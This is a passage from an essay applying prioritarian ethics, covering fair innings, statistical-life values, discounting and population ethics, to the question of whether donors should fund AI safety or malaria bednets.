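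A cost-per-life figure counts the two children equally, which already gives the poorer child about nine times the weight that a strict utilitarian would. A prioritarian with γ = 1 gives each unit of the poorer child's well-being 6.6 times the weight, but barely needs to adjust this figure because the poorer child also gains less well-being from being saved. Weighting the poorer child's life by 6.6 would include the extra priority but ignore the smaller benefit. A weight of that size is right only at about γ = 2, and it would lower AI safety's standing by a factor of 4.2.

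### Fair innings and remaining years

The philosopher John Harris argued in 1985 that everyone should have an equal chance to reach a certain age, a "fair innings", and that any years after it are a bonus. *Fair innings?* replaces this threshold with a gradual preference for the young. It uses a case from Greg Bognar in which one dose of a drug could give ten more healthy years to either a 20-year-old or a 70-year-old. A utilitarian is indifferent between the two patients, but both ex ante and ex post prioritarians choose the 20-year-old. Ex ante prioritarians do so because the 70-year-old has the higher expected lifetime well-being, and ex post prioritarians do so because the 20-year-old would have a much shorter life if they died now.

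Ex post and ex ante prioritarians can still differ a lot in how strongly they favour the young. Suppose a two-year-old and a 40-year-old both live on $2 a day and would both reach 60 if they survive the present danger. The child has 2.9 times as many years to gain. An ex post prioritarian with γ = 1 values saving the child 8.4 times as highly as saving the adult. But if the danger is small, the ratio for an ex ante prioritarian stays close to 2.9, because both people can expect to live to about 60. Children saved by nets count as far worse off than the poor adults around them only on the ex post view. The difference between the views narrows where children face a high risk of death, because that risk lowers their expected lifetime well-being.

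On the ex post view, however, a rich toddler killed in a catastrophe has also had almost no life, so at γ = 1 saving that child is worth about as much as saving a poor toddler. The group with the strongest claim then includes nearly all young children, and under-fives make up about 8 percent of humanity. Priority can therefore favor the worst-off by a factor of at most about 12, rather than 50.

Some people reject the whole-life perspective and consider only the life a person has left. On this remaining-life account, the 20-year-old and the 70-year-old have equal claims to the drug, because both face death now and would gain ten years. Nor does a hard childhood strengthen anyone's claim to rescue on this account.

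Counting only people's remaining lives can remove the extra weight on the poor when we compare AI risk with global poverty. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, use a model with a single period, so nobody in it has a past. If death counts as zero for everyone, an ex post prioritarian always puts a higher value on saving the richer of two people at equal risk, because both would be equally badly off dead and the richer person gains more from survival. Ex ante prioritarians favour the poorer person if g, the function that gives extra weight to the worse-off, is more sharply curved than the logarithm. An ex post prioritarian who wants to favour bednets has to count whole lives, as Adler (2025) argues we should in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*.

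The whole-life account gives extreme results for newborns. When γ is 1 or more, g falls without limit as lifetime well-being approaches zero, so the ex post value of saving a newborn grows without limit as the age of death approaches zero. Adler and colleagues note that the logarithm therefore cannot be used when death leaves someone with a lifetime well-being of exactly zero. On the philosopher Jeff McMahan's account, by contrast, death is worse for someone with strong psychological ties to their own future, so a newborn loses less by dying than an older child does. Adler treats infant deaths separately from his main case.

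GiveWell's (2025) age weights follow neither account. GiveWell values doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1, and preventing a death at 84 for a newborn, 127 for a child aged one to four, 134 for a five-year-old, 86 for a 40-year-old and 12 for someone over 80.

Much of this curve comes from surveys. In early 2019, GiveWell relied on its staff's values, which put a child's life at 48 and an adult's at 85. It then paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey about 2,000 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya. They valued saving a child under five 1.1 to 1.9 times as much as saving someone older. GiveWell set both values to 100 and then used a survey of about 70 large donors to adjust them by age. It calls the result unsatisfactory and plans to revisit it.

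Under GiveWell's weights, saving a child aged one to four counts about 1.5 times as much as saving a 40-year-old. This slightly strengthens the case for bed nets relative to preventing extinction, which would kill people of every age. But the effect is small compared with the tenfold steps in the table of risk reductions, each of which is larger than even the ex post ratio of 8.4.

### Willingness to pay for safety

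Government cost-benefit analysis usually measures the benefit of saving lives differently, using the value of a statistical life. This is the amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, the value is $10 million. *How to value a person's life* (Broome 2022) traces this approach to transport and environmental economists, while health economists developed measures based on years of healthy life.

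The value of a statistical life rises with income because richer people have more well-being to lose and a dollar matters less to them, so they will pay more to protect their lives. At η = 1, with the zero point at $1 a day, a day of life is worth $1.39 to someone on $2 a day and about $461 to someone on $100. To make the two values equal, an analyst would have to multiply the poorer person's figure by 332, the full prioritarian dollar weight from the earlier example.

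Adler and colleagues compare this method with social welfare functions, formulas that rank policies by people's well-being instead of their willingness to pay. The utilitarian function also gives more value to saving the rich, but prioritarian ones need not. In the American simulation in *Fair innings?*, the value of a statistical life is generally more than 20 times as high at the 90th percentile of income as at the 10th. The corresponding ratio is between 0.5 and 3 for all the utilitarian and prioritarian functions tested.

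Government agencies rarely apply the income differences openly. Adler and colleagues describe a proposal to use a higher value for airline passengers, who are richer than average and would have paid for the extra safety themselves. Public and political resistance defeated even that proposal. Agencies normally use a single average for a whole country, which hides the differences between citizens but not between countries.

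Shulman and Thornley's argument for preventing catastrophes depends on such an average. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and after heavy discounting for a ten-year delay, the benefit is $646 billion, which exceeds the package's $400 billion cost. Yet the package costs $2.2 million per American life saved, and it could fail the same cost-benefit test in a country where people can afford to pay little for safety. Their argument gives a rich government a good reason to spend more of its own budget on preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't give a donor any reason to fund AI safety instead of bed nets.

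### Catastrophes that leave survivors

The poor would die in proportion to their numbers in an extinction, but they might die at a higher or lower rate than others in a lesser catastrophe. The limit of 1/s changes with their share of the deaths. Shulman and Thornley assume that everyone has an equal chance of dying and do not break the deaths down by income.

Who would die first depends on the kind of catastrophe. If an AI disaster disrupted harvests, trade or medical supplies, people in extreme poverty would be at high risk because they have few savings and already struggle to buy food. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate of 5.5 billion expected deaths from famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, which suggests that the damage could spread far beyond the countries attacked. If the disaster began with an attack on automated infrastructure or a war between AI powers,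 the first deaths would probably be in richer countries. Subsistence farmers might survive the early stages better than city dwellers who depend on electricity and long supply chains.

The numbers below assume 800 million people in extreme poverty.

| Catastrophe | Very poor share of deaths | Most that priority can lower AI work's standing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion die, the very poor at half the average rate | 5% | 20 times |
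| 5 billion die, everyone at the same rate | 10% | 10 times |
| 5 billion die, including all the very poor | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 1 billion die, including all the very poor | 80% | 1.25 times |

In the last case, preventing the catastrophe would be aid to the poor, and even a donor who gave the poor unlimited priority would judge it by nearly the same cost per life saved as everyone else.

An ex post prioritarian would also count survivors' losses. Hundreds of millions of people who are not poor today could end up hungry and without medical care, and the weight on their losses would depend on how their lives turned out, not on how well off they were before. On this view, counting only deaths would understate the value of prevention.

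## Whether priority to the worse-off discounts richer future generations

Most of AI safety's lead over bednets in the longtermist estimates comes from people who are not yet born. If those people will be far better off than today's poor, prioritarians have a reason to give less weight to benefits for them. The argument has four premises:

1. People in the far future will be much better off than people in extreme poverty today.
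2. A benefit of a given size matters less the better off its recipient is.
3. Work on AI risk mainly benefits people in the far future.
4. The difference in weight is large enough to outweigh the much larger total benefit to future people.

It follows that helping today's poor comes first. People who make this argument often leave out the fourth premise, but the argument fails without it, because an enormous benefit is still enormous after a modest discount.

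Suppose a fixed number of future people will certainly exist, so work on AI can affect only how good their lives are. This assumption excludes preventing extinction, which adds lives and raises separate problems, but it fits some AI catastrophes well. Greaves and MacAskill point out that a superintelligence in control of the world would find a large workforce useful for almost any goal, and that an authoritarian ruler might want a great many human followers. The future population, which might consist mostly of AI systems, would then be very large with or without a catastrophe.

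### Two replies

In a 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and MacAskill gave two replies to this argument. The first is that future people may not be better off. Well-being has risen substantially over time, but climate change, misaligned AI or a repressive world regime could leave future people worse off than today's extremely poor. Many longtermist projects aim to prevent those futures or to improve the lives of people in them.

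Even a small chance that future people will be very badly off matters a great deal to an ex post prioritarian. For example, today's extremely poor might have a well-being of 1, while future people have a 99 percent chance of a well-being of 100 and a 1 percent chance of a well-being of 1. With γ = 2, a small benefit to someone at 100 has a ten-thousandth of the weight of the same benefit to someone at 1. The 1 percent chance therefore makes the average weight on a benefit to future people about 101 times what it would be if they were certain to be at 100.

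The second reply is that longtermist projects lead by such a wide margin that only an extreme weighting could reverse the ranking. Elsewhere in the draft, though, Greaves and MacAskill say only that the best longtermist option is probably at least ten times better than the best short-term one. If future people are ten times as well off as today's poor, a moderate degree of priority (γ = 1) would cancel a tenfold lead, so the reply depends on the much larger margins in the 2021 paper.

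### How much priority would reverse the ranking

If future people are k times as well off as today's poor, a small benefit counts k^γ times as much for the poor. Suppose AI safety produces R times as much well-being per dollar as bednets, spread over many future people in small amounts. Priority cancels that lead when k^γ = R, so the break-even value is

γ = log R / log k.

The table gives the result for the three baseline estimates of the size of the future.

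| How well off future people are, relative to today's poor | Restricted estimate (R = 4,000) | Low estimate (R = 40 million) | Main estimate (R = 40 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12.0 | 25.3 | 45.2 |
| 10 times | 3.6 | 7.6 | 13.6 |
| 100 times | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 times | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

To judge whether a value of γ is extreme, we can apply it to two people, one twice as well off as the other. At γ = 13.6, a small benefit to the worse-off person counts as much as a benefit about 12,000 times as large spread over many people at the higher level, which hardly anyone would accept. At γ = 3.6 the ratio is 12, and at γ = 1.8 it is 3.5, which many prioritarians could accept. The second reply therefore works on the main estimate, but it fails on the restricted estimate if future people are a hundred times as well off as the poor.

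A hundredfold difference in yearly well-being is hard to get from consumption alone. If η = 1 and the zero point is $1 a day, someone needs about $1,000 a day to have ten times the well-being of someone on $2 a day, and about 10³⁰ dollars a day to have a hundred times as much.

Differences in lifespan can widen the gap. On the same assumptions, a child who lives to 60 on $2 a day has a lifetime well-being of 42, and a future person who lives to 80 on $100 a day has 368, about nine times as much. This is roughly the right comparison for an ex ante prioritarian if the child's risk of dying is small. But an ex post prioritarian compares the future person with a child who would otherwise die at two, and saving that child raises their lifetime well-being from 1.4 to 42. Averaging the priority weight over that gain gives break-even values of 2.1, 3.9 and 6.5, close to those in the hundredfold row.

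These break-even values also depend on a guess about how much good AI safety spending does. If $1 billion averted the catastrophe in one case in 10,000 instead of one in 100, AI safety's lead on the restricted estimate would fall from 4,000 to 40. The break-even γ would then be 1.6 if future people are ten times as well off and 0.8 if they are a hundred times as well off, so even a mild prioritarian could favor bednets.

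### Small gains and large losses

The break-even calculation treats every benefit to future people as a small improvement to an already good life. But a catastrophe that made people poor would be a large loss, and most of its moral weight would come from the final part of the decline, when people are worst off.

A utilitarian counts a future person's fall in welfare from 100 to 1 as 99 times as important as a poor person's rise from 1 to 2. At γ = 2, where g(u) = −1/u, the fall is worth 0.99 and the rise 0.5, so the fall still counts about twice as much. Raising γ further never makes the fall count less than the rise, because the fall includes the step from 2 to 1, which counts as much as the rise. Priority can therefore divide AI safety's lead by at most 99, so a 4,000-fold lead never drops below about 40-fold.

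That limit disappears if the catastrophe leaves people better off than today's poor. The next table starts from the restricted estimate, on which a utilitarian ranks AI safety 4,000 times above poverty relief in every row. For simplicity, it treats the benefit of poverty relief as a rise from 1 to 2.

| What AI work does for future people | Lead at γ = 1 | Lead at γ = 2 | Lead at γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
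| Gives a small gain to people at 100 | 58 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Prevents a fall from 100 to 30 | 99 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| Prevents a fall from 100 to 3 | 209 | 27 | 6 |
| Prevents a fall from 100 to 1 | 268 | 80 | 54 |
| Prevents a fall from 100 to 0.1 | 399 | 800 | 5,300 |

By 2021, Greaves and MacAskill had replaced their two replies with a single sentence. After arguing that risk aversion strengthens their case because their projects guard against catastrophes, they add that similar remarks apply to ex post prioritarianism. They are right if the alternative is to make a good future better. At γ = 2, preventing a fall from 100 to 1 counts 199 times as much as an equally large gain from 100 to 199.

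Giving priority to the worse-off usually does not strengthen the case for AI safety over poverty relief, because the poor are badly off whether or not a catastrophe happens. In the table, priority reduces AI safety's lead everywhere except in the bottom row at γ = 3. At γ = 2, future people's well-being would have to fall below 0.02, a fiftieth of the level of today's poor, for priority to increase the lead. Priority could also increase the lead if future lives were worse than nothing, but the formula does not cover well-being below zero.

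The 2021 claim depends on the words "ex post". Suppose each future person has a 1 percent chance of ending up with a well-being of 1 and otherwise lives at 100. Their expected well-being is 99.01, so an ex ante prioritarian treats a cut in that risk as a small gain to someone very well off. At γ = 2, AI safety's lead falls to 0.8, as in the top row, even though the catastrophe would leave people as badly off as today's poor.

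The ex post view, however, also strengthens the claim of children who die young. Suppose, using the earlier lifetime figures, that the catastrophe would leave future people living to 60 on $2 a day instead of to 80 on $100 a day. Preventing it would then have a lead of 15 over saving a two-year-old from malaria at γ = 2, but only 0.5 at γ = 3. A strong prioritarian would then choose bednets, unless the catastrophe also cut many lives short.

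### Discounting for growth

Economists apply similar reasoning to money. To compare a cost today with a benefit decades from now, they commonly use a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = pure time preference + η × growth rate of consumption.

With η = 1.5, growth of 2 percent a year and no pure time preference, a dollar a hundred years from now counts for about 5 cents today, because people will be about seven times as rich. The prioritarian discount has the same form, but the weight on a unit of well-being falls each year by γ times the growth rate of well-being.

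In *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* (2013), the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber derive a formula that includes both effects. For η between 0 and 1, the multiplier on growth becomes η + (1 − η)γ. With η = 0.5 and growth of 2 percent, the discount rate is 1 percent without priority and 3 percent at γ = 2. With priority, a dollar in a hundred years therefore counts for 5 cents instead of 37.

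Over longer periods, small differences in the discount rate have enormous effects. In *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate* (2013), Fleurbaey and Zuber calculate that a dollar invested today must return $1,044 in 500 years to be worthwhile at a rate of 1.4 percent, and $609,848 at 2.7 percent.

Pure time preference, by contrast, gives a benefit less weight merely because it comes later. Mogensen says in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers broadly agree the rate should be zero. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. Cowen (2007) argues in *Caring about the Distant Future* that even if future people are richer, this gives us no reason to discount for time separately, because we can give their gains less weight directly.

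Pure time preference would discount the well-being of a poor person in the year 3000 almost to nothing, while priority to the worse-off would give it the same weight as the well-being of an equally poor person today.

The discount for growth also stops increasing when growth stops. Growth of 1 percent a year for 10,000 years would multiply well-being by about 10⁴³, so it cannot continue through a future of a million years. Once well-being levels off at, say, a hundred times that of today's poor, the priority discount stays at 100^γ however long humanity survives. The break-even calculation can therefore use a single value of k for the whole future.

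### When the discount rate falls below zero

Fleurbaey and Zuber start with discount rates for pairs of people, whereas the usual rates describe an average person in an average future. They ask what yearly return would justify taking a dollar from a particular person today to benefit a particular person later. This return is positive if the recipient is richer than the payer and negative if the recipient is poorer.

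A project's discount rate comes from averaging the values that future dollars have for the people who receive them. Over long periods, that average depends mostly on the dollars that reach the worst-off people in the worst scenarios, because growth makes everyone else's dollars count for almost nothing. A small chance of a poor future can therefore make the long-run rate far lower than average growth implies.

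In their example, half the population is rich and consumes five times as much as the poor half, and η = 2. There is a 90 percent chance that the consumption of the rich grows by 1.5 percent a year and that of the poor by 1.3 percent. Otherwise nobody's consumption ever changes. Everyone shares the project's costs and benefits equally.

| Years ahead | Rich payer today, poor recipient under stagnation | Poor payer today, rich recipient under growth | Project with the same return in both scenarios | Project that pays only under stagnation |
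|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −6.4% | 9.4% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 100 | −3.2% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 200 | −1.6% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 0% |

Fleurbaey and Zuber also list negative rates for a third project, which returns somewhat more under stagnation than under growth. The minus signs appear to be misprints, because their formula gives the same numbers with a plus sign. The two projects in the table also have no negative rates, because stagnation leaves the poor no worse off than they are now.

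The discount rate does turn negative if consumption declines in the bad scenario. With a decline of 1 percent a year, the rate for the project with equal returns is 0.2 percent over 100 years and −0.8 percent over 200 years, and it approaches −2 percent over longer periods. When the rate is negative, a dollar for the future counts for more than a dollar today, even though there is a 90 percent chance that future people will be richer. Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that climate policy may justify a negative rate because its benefits are greatest when the climate turns out badly, and because the poorest people may be the most vulnerable.

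The discount rate can be negative simply because the payer is rich, as the table shows. A negative rate of this kind gives a rich donor a reason to help poor people in the future instead of spending the money on themselves, but it does not by itself show that the donor should favour those people over today's poor. To choose between the two groups, the donor needs the rate calculated with a poor person today as the payer. That rate is negative only if there is a large enough chance that the future recipients will be even poorer.

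Some rules that favour the worse-off also raise the discount rate. Fleurbaey and Zuber consider a rule that scores an outcome by its "equally distributed equivalent", the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it. A person's weight then depends on how other people in the same outcome fare, as it does for many egalitarians. Suppose consumption will either grow or shrink by 1 percent a year for as long as humanity lasts. With η = 2, the long-run rate for a safe investment approaches −2 percent for a utilitarian, but is about +3 percent under Fleurbaey and Zuber's rule, given a moderate aversion to inequality and a long enough future. In the shrinking world, people a century from now are much better off than the generations after them, so the rule gives their gains little weight.

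Fleurbaey and Zuber warn against using any discount rate for policies that change the chance of a catastrophe, because discount rates are designed for small changes in consumption and a catastrophe could leave everyone deprived. They propose comparing the two outcomes as a whole and dividing the difference in value by the value of a dollar to the person who pays. The earlier comparison of a fall from 100 to 1 with a rise from 1 to 2 follows the same approach.

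### Which AI work loses priority

The richer-future argument is strongest against work that would make an already good future better, such as efforts to raise living standards after poverty has disappeared. With γ = 2 and future people at 100, this work ranks below poverty relief on the restricted estimate but far above it on the main one. The argument also weakens the case for preventing milder forms of bad rule, under which people would be less free but still much better off than today's poor.

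The argument that future generations deserve less priority because they will be richer has much less force against work to prevent a takeover or a dictatorship that would leave huge numbers of people, or AI systems with morally important lives, as badly off as the extremely poor are now. If the victims would be even worse off than the extremely poor, a strong enough priority for the worst-off favours this work over poverty relief.

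Many AI safety projects would reduce the risk of both mild and severe outcomes. Suppose that, of the well-being a project protects, a tenth would otherwise be lost in falls from 100 to 1 and the rest in falls from 100 to 30. At γ = 2, on the restricted estimate, the project does about ten times as much good per dollar as poverty relief, and the severe outcomes account for about three-quarters of its value. A prioritarian who funds AI safety should therefore look for projects that target the worst futures people could survive to live in, such as a permanent dictatorship, even if milder failures are more likely.

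## Priority and people who might never exist

Preventing an AI dictatorship would improve lives that were going to exist anyway, while preventing extinction mostly allows new lives to begin. Even on Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the future, 10¹⁴ lives, the 8 billion people alive now are less than 0.01 percent of the lives at stake. A prioritarian who compares extinction prevention with aid therefore has to decide how much it matters whether a person comes into existence, which the usual statement of prioritarianism doesn't specify.

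### Why the formula needs another rule

A child at risk of malaria has some level of lifetime well-being whether or not a bed net saves them, so prioritarians can compare the two levels. Someone who is never born has no such level, and philosophers disagree about whether being born can benefit a person.

The mathematics has the same gap. When the same people exist in both outcomes, only differences in g matter, so adding 5 to everyone's g doesn't affect the comparison. When the outcomes contain different numbers of people, adding 5 raises the value of each extra life by 5. Prioritarians therefore have to specify the level of well-being at which a new life adds nothing.

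The standard formula cannot settle this. At γ = 2 it becomes −1/u, which is negative for every life worth living, so taken literally it implies that each new person makes the world worse, however happy they are. Adding a constant to make g(0) = 0 would fix this, but only when γ is below 1. When γ is 1 or more, g falls without limit as well-being approaches zero, so prioritarians need either a positive level of well-being at which a new life adds no value or a different function near zero.

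### Summing over everyone who ever lives

Holtug (2007), in *On Giving Priority to Possible Future People*, adds up weighted well-being over everyone who ever lives and counts each new person's well-being from zero. Although the weights are meant to favour the badly off, they make creating someone at level 10 better than giving ten units to an existing person whose level is already positive, because the first units of well-being have the greatest weight. If g is the square root (the standard formula at γ = 0.5, apart from a constant factor), a new life at 10 adds 3.2, while raising a poor person from 2 to 12 adds 2.0.

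It also worsens a well-known problem for utilitarians. Parfit's "repugnant conclusion" is that, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. With the square root, the second population doesn't need to be as large to count as better.

| Population | Level of each person | Total well-being | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
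| 1 billion | 100 | **100 billion** | 10 billion |
| 11 billion | 1 | 11 billion | **11 billion** |

A utilitarian would need more than 100 billion people at level 1 before preferring the larger population, while the prioritarian needs just over 10 billion, or just over 3.2 billion at γ = 0.75. Holtug calls this the super-repugnant conclusion, because the larger population can be better even when it contains less total well-being. Anyone who accepts this conclusion would have to prefer 11 billion people at level 1 under a permanent AI dictatorship to 1 billion free people at level 100.

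Holtug still thinks prioritarianism is more plausible overall than total utilitarianism, partly because of its implications for miserable lives. Both views imply that enough slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion terrible ones, but prioritarianism requires a larger number of slightly bad lives. Prioritarians also hold that creating a person with welfare of −10 does more harm than creating a person with welfare of 10 does good.

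The square root doesn't cover negative levels, but the function g(u) = 1 − e^(−u/10) does. On this function, a life at 10 adds 0.63 and a life at −10 subtracts 1.72. If everyone in the future lives at one of those two levels, a utilitarian considers the future worse than extinction once more than half of them are at −10, while a prioritarian who uses this function does so once 27 percent are. The case for preventing extinction is therefore more sensitive to the chance of a very bad future on this prioritarian view than on the utilitarian one.

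Segall's *The Future of Equality* (2025) combines prioritarianism with egalitarianism and discounts the status of merely possible people. One chapter is on the "Super Repugnant Conclusion", and another, judging by its title, argues that possible persons count but their "claims" don't. A discount could keep 11 billion possible people at level 1 from outranking a billion existing people at level 100. But if both populations are merely possible, the same discount applies to each, and the larger one still ranks higher. A flat discount therefore can't solve the problem without some further principle.

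In the earlier lifetime figures, a net raises a child's lifetime well-being from 1.4 to 42, and a future person who lives to 80 on $100 a day has 368. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate puts AI safety 4,000 times ahead of nets if every life counts equally. A utilitarian who counts these differences in well-being would put the lead at about 37,000, and the sum of square roots reduces it to about 15,000. Raising γ further shrinks the lead until it reaches a minimum of about 12,000 at γ = 0.7. Beyond that the lead grows again, because the extra weight on the first units of well-being in each new life outweighs the extra weight on the child.

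### Critical levels

In *Prioritarianism for variable populations*, Brown (2007) argues that the simplest version of prioritarianism is untenable when population size varies, and proposes several revisions. One way to revise the formula is to set a critical level c, so that each life contributes g(u) − g(c). A new life then improves the world only if it is above c. With c = 4 and g as the square root, the 11 billion people at level 1 contribute −11 billion and the 1 billion at level 100 contribute 8 billion, so this version avoids the repugnant conclusion.

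The drawback of a critical level is that creating someone whose life is worth living, but below that level, makes the world worse. Creating enough people at level 1 would be worse than creating a few people whose lives are not worth living. Prioritarians who adopt a critical level can also still prefer less well-being spread across more people. With c = 4, 2.8 billion people at level 25 contribute 8.4 billion, which is more than 1 billion people at level 100 contribute, although total well-being is 70 billion instead of 100 billion.

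A critical level weakens the case for preventing extinction but leaves the value of aid unchanged, because a child who already exists counts even if their life ends up below c. If the critical level is 100 on the lifetime scale, each future person who lives to 80 on $100 a day adds 9.2, and AI safety's lead on the restricted estimate falls from 15,000 to about 7,000. But a future person who lives to 60 on $2 a day subtracts 3.6. If survival meant permanent poverty of that kind, extinction would be the better outcome, even though the people in that future would be glad to be alive.

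### Priority for people who exist either way

Another option is to give priority only to people who exist in both outcomes we are comparing, and to count everyone else's well-being without extra weight. Children at risk of malaria would then get priority, while future people whose existence depends on avoiding extinction would not. Holtug rejects this option because it can produce inconsistent rankings, as the following example shows, with g as the square root.

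| Outcome | Person P | Person Q | Person R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 4 | never exists |
| B | 36 | 25 | never exists |
| C | 36 | never exists | 25 |

B is better than A, because P and Q exist in both and the square roots of their well-being add up to 11 in B and 10 in A. C is as good as B, since P is unaffected and R replaces Q at the same level. C should therefore be better than A. But in a direct comparison of A and C, only P exists in both. P loses 28 units in C, and priority applies to this loss, while R has only 21 units more than Q had. As long as each unit P loses counts at least as much as a unit of R's well-being, A is better than C.

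*Priority, Not Equality, for Possible People* (Nebel 2017) ties priority to complaints. On this view, a person has a complaint against a choice if some alternative would have left them better off and the choice failed to maximise their expected well-being, given that they exist. The complaint is stronger the more they lose and the worse off they are. We should choose the option with the weakest complaints, discounted by how likely they are to arise. If no option gives anyone a complaint, we should choose the impartially best one.

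Nebel illustrates this with a choice made before anyone knows whether Ann or Bob will be born. The safe option gives whoever is born a well-being of 49. The risky option gives Ann 0 if she is born, or Bob slightly more than 98 if he is. Ann would have a stronger complaint against the risky option than Bob would have against the safe one, so we should choose the safe one. If the risky option also changed who was born, nobody could be made better or worse off, so nobody would have a complaint and the risky option would be best.

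Nebel's proposal is a reply to *Priority or Equality for Possible People?* (Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey 2016), which defends an egalitarian rule for choices that affect who exists but not how many people exist. That rule therefore doesn't cover extinction, but Nebel's does. Nebel's rule also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because someone who never exists can't have a complaint.

If we add up complaints, the choice between nets and AI safety depends almost entirely on people alive now. The earlier figures for that group, $12,500 per life for AI safety and $5,500 for nets, then apply, with extra weight for the worst-off. The size of the future would matter only if the complaints on both sides were equally strong, though Nebel allows that some defenders of the view might let impartial goodness outweigh complaints in some cases.

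The rule also weakens the case against a lasting dictatorship. Over several generations, different choices lead to different people being born. Someone who grows up under an AI dictatorship could not complain that an earlier donor should have prevented it, because they would not have existed if the donor had succeeded. Nebel mentions that one could add a complaint for people whose lives are not worth living, but this would not give a complaint to someone whose life is poor and unfree yet worth living.

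### Leaving possible people to other principles

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) denies that we have prioritarian reasons to have children. He says that people who never exist are not among the badly off. He concludes that prioritarian principles don't apply when different people would exist in different outcomes, and that "we need other principles" for those cases.

Francis (2022), in *The Welfare Diffusion Objection to Prioritarianism*, argues that prioritarians can't set the problem aside so easily. The argument measures well-being in years of good life and can be put in three steps:

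1. Prioritarians prefer two people at 50 and 49 to the same two people at 100 and 1.
2. One person at 100 seems at least as good as two people at 50 and 49, because the total is larger and the person who exists in both cases is better off.
3. One person at 100 is therefore better than the same person at 100 plus a second person at 1.

But the second person has a life worth living and takes nothing from the first. An egalitarian could say that adding this person makes the world worse by creating inequality. Prioritarians can't say this, because they care only about each person's absolute level of well-being. Francis concludes that they should give up the second step and accept that it can be no worse to have less well-being spread among more people.

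The same reasoning works with large populations. On Francis's view, adding twenty billion people at 1 to a population of ten billion at 100 doesn't make the world worse. If everyone then moves to 20, many prioritarians would call the change an improvement, because two people rise from 1 to 20 for each person who falls from 100 to 20. It follows that a world of thirty billion people at 20 is not worse than a world of ten billion at 100, which Francis finds hard to believe.

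Prioritarians could reply that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, or that priority is about what we ought to do, not which outcomes are better. Francis considers the second reply more plausible than the first. Prioritarians could also give priority only to people whose lives are not worth living and count everyone else's well-being equally. That would avoid the problem, but most children saved by nets would then get no extra weight.

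A donor cannot rank the two causes using Parfit's position alone. If the added principle is total utilitarianism, the number of future lives dominates the comparison again. If it gives no weight to creating happy people, only effects on people who will exist anyway count. The inconsistency Holtug describes could also still arise, because it occurs whenever a unit of well-being has different values in different comparisons.

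### Views that are not simple sums

Holtug's form of prioritarianism is additive, meaning that a world's value is the sum of separate contributions from each individual. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) examines whether the case for preventing extinction depends on this feature. In one of its examples, ten billion people live at well-being level 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. A utilitarian prefers creating new people if there would be more than 6.7 billion of them, and a prioritarian who sums the square roots of well-being levels prefers it above 3.4 billion. Someone who cares about average well-being never prefers it, because the average would stay below 1.5, while raising everyone would bring it to 2.

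On additive views, survival can be enormously good or bad when the future contains many lives. Each life below the critical level makes survival worse.

Average views avoid this dependence on numbers only if few other individuals exist. Suppose N individuals with average well-being m exist whatever we do, and we add n people at level w. The average changes by

n(w − m) / (N + n).

When N is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − m)/N. Each new person then adds an amount proportional to w − m, just as on a critical-level view with m as the critical level. Tarsney and Thomas prove more generally that, as the unaffected population grows, average utilitarianism comes to agree with critical-level utilitarianism, and several egalitarian views come to agree with prioritarianism. Likewise, a view that averages g(u) over everyone comes to agree with a critical-level version of prioritarianism.

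The unaffected population could be very large if animals count. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, but Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Even when weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, those mammals are equivalent to about 2 × 10¹³ humans.

In a 2020 draft, they compare adding 10¹⁷ future people at welfare level 2 with raising ten billion present people from level 1 to 1.5. If nobody else exists, the first is only twice as valuable as the second for an average utilitarian. It is about 4,000 times as valuable if there is also an unaffected population of 10¹³ at an average level of zero, and about 40 million times if that population is 10²⁰.

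One could object that only individuals whom our choices might affect should count. Tarsney and Thomas reply that anyone who wants to make the world better should consider the whole world, and that most choices have little effect on how many wild animals will live at each level of well-being over the next century. Their result still depends on how well off the unaffected population is. If that population is mainly small animals with short lives, its average well-being is probably close to zero, and most human lives would raise it. If it is mainly flourishing alien civilisations, adding humans could lower the average.

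Not every view comes to match ordinary prioritarianism. One rule ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight given to the person ranked just below. With a large enough unaffected population, this rule behaves like leximin with a very high critical level, so adding excellent lives can make the world worse if enough slightly better lives already exist. Tarsney and Thomas call this result crazy, but anyone who accepts it could reject the argument from the size of the future.

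The table compares AI safety with bednets under each option. AI safety's leads over bednets are calculated from the restricted estimate and, unless stated otherwise, assume that future people live to 80 on $100 a day.

| Treatment of possible people | Case for preventing extinction against aid |
|---|---|
| Sum the square roots of everyone's well-being (Holtug) | AI safety leads by about 15,000 |
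| Subtract a critical level of 100 | AI safety leads by about 7,000, but survival is worse than extinction if everyone lives to 60 on $2 a day |
| Average g(u) over everyone | The number of future people matters greatly if a large population exists anyway; survival counts as good only if future people raise the average |
| Give priority only to people who exist either way | AI safety leads by about 3,700 if the child's gain gets a weight of 10, but rankings can be inconsistent |
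| Discount possible people, as Segall proposes | The lead shrinks with the discount, to about 150 if the sum of square roots counts possible lives at one-hundredth |
| Count only complaints (Nebel) | Future lives that depend on survival drop out; if $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, nets lead by 2.3 before any priority |
| Leave these cases to other principles (Parfit) | No ranking until the donor adds a principle for future lives |

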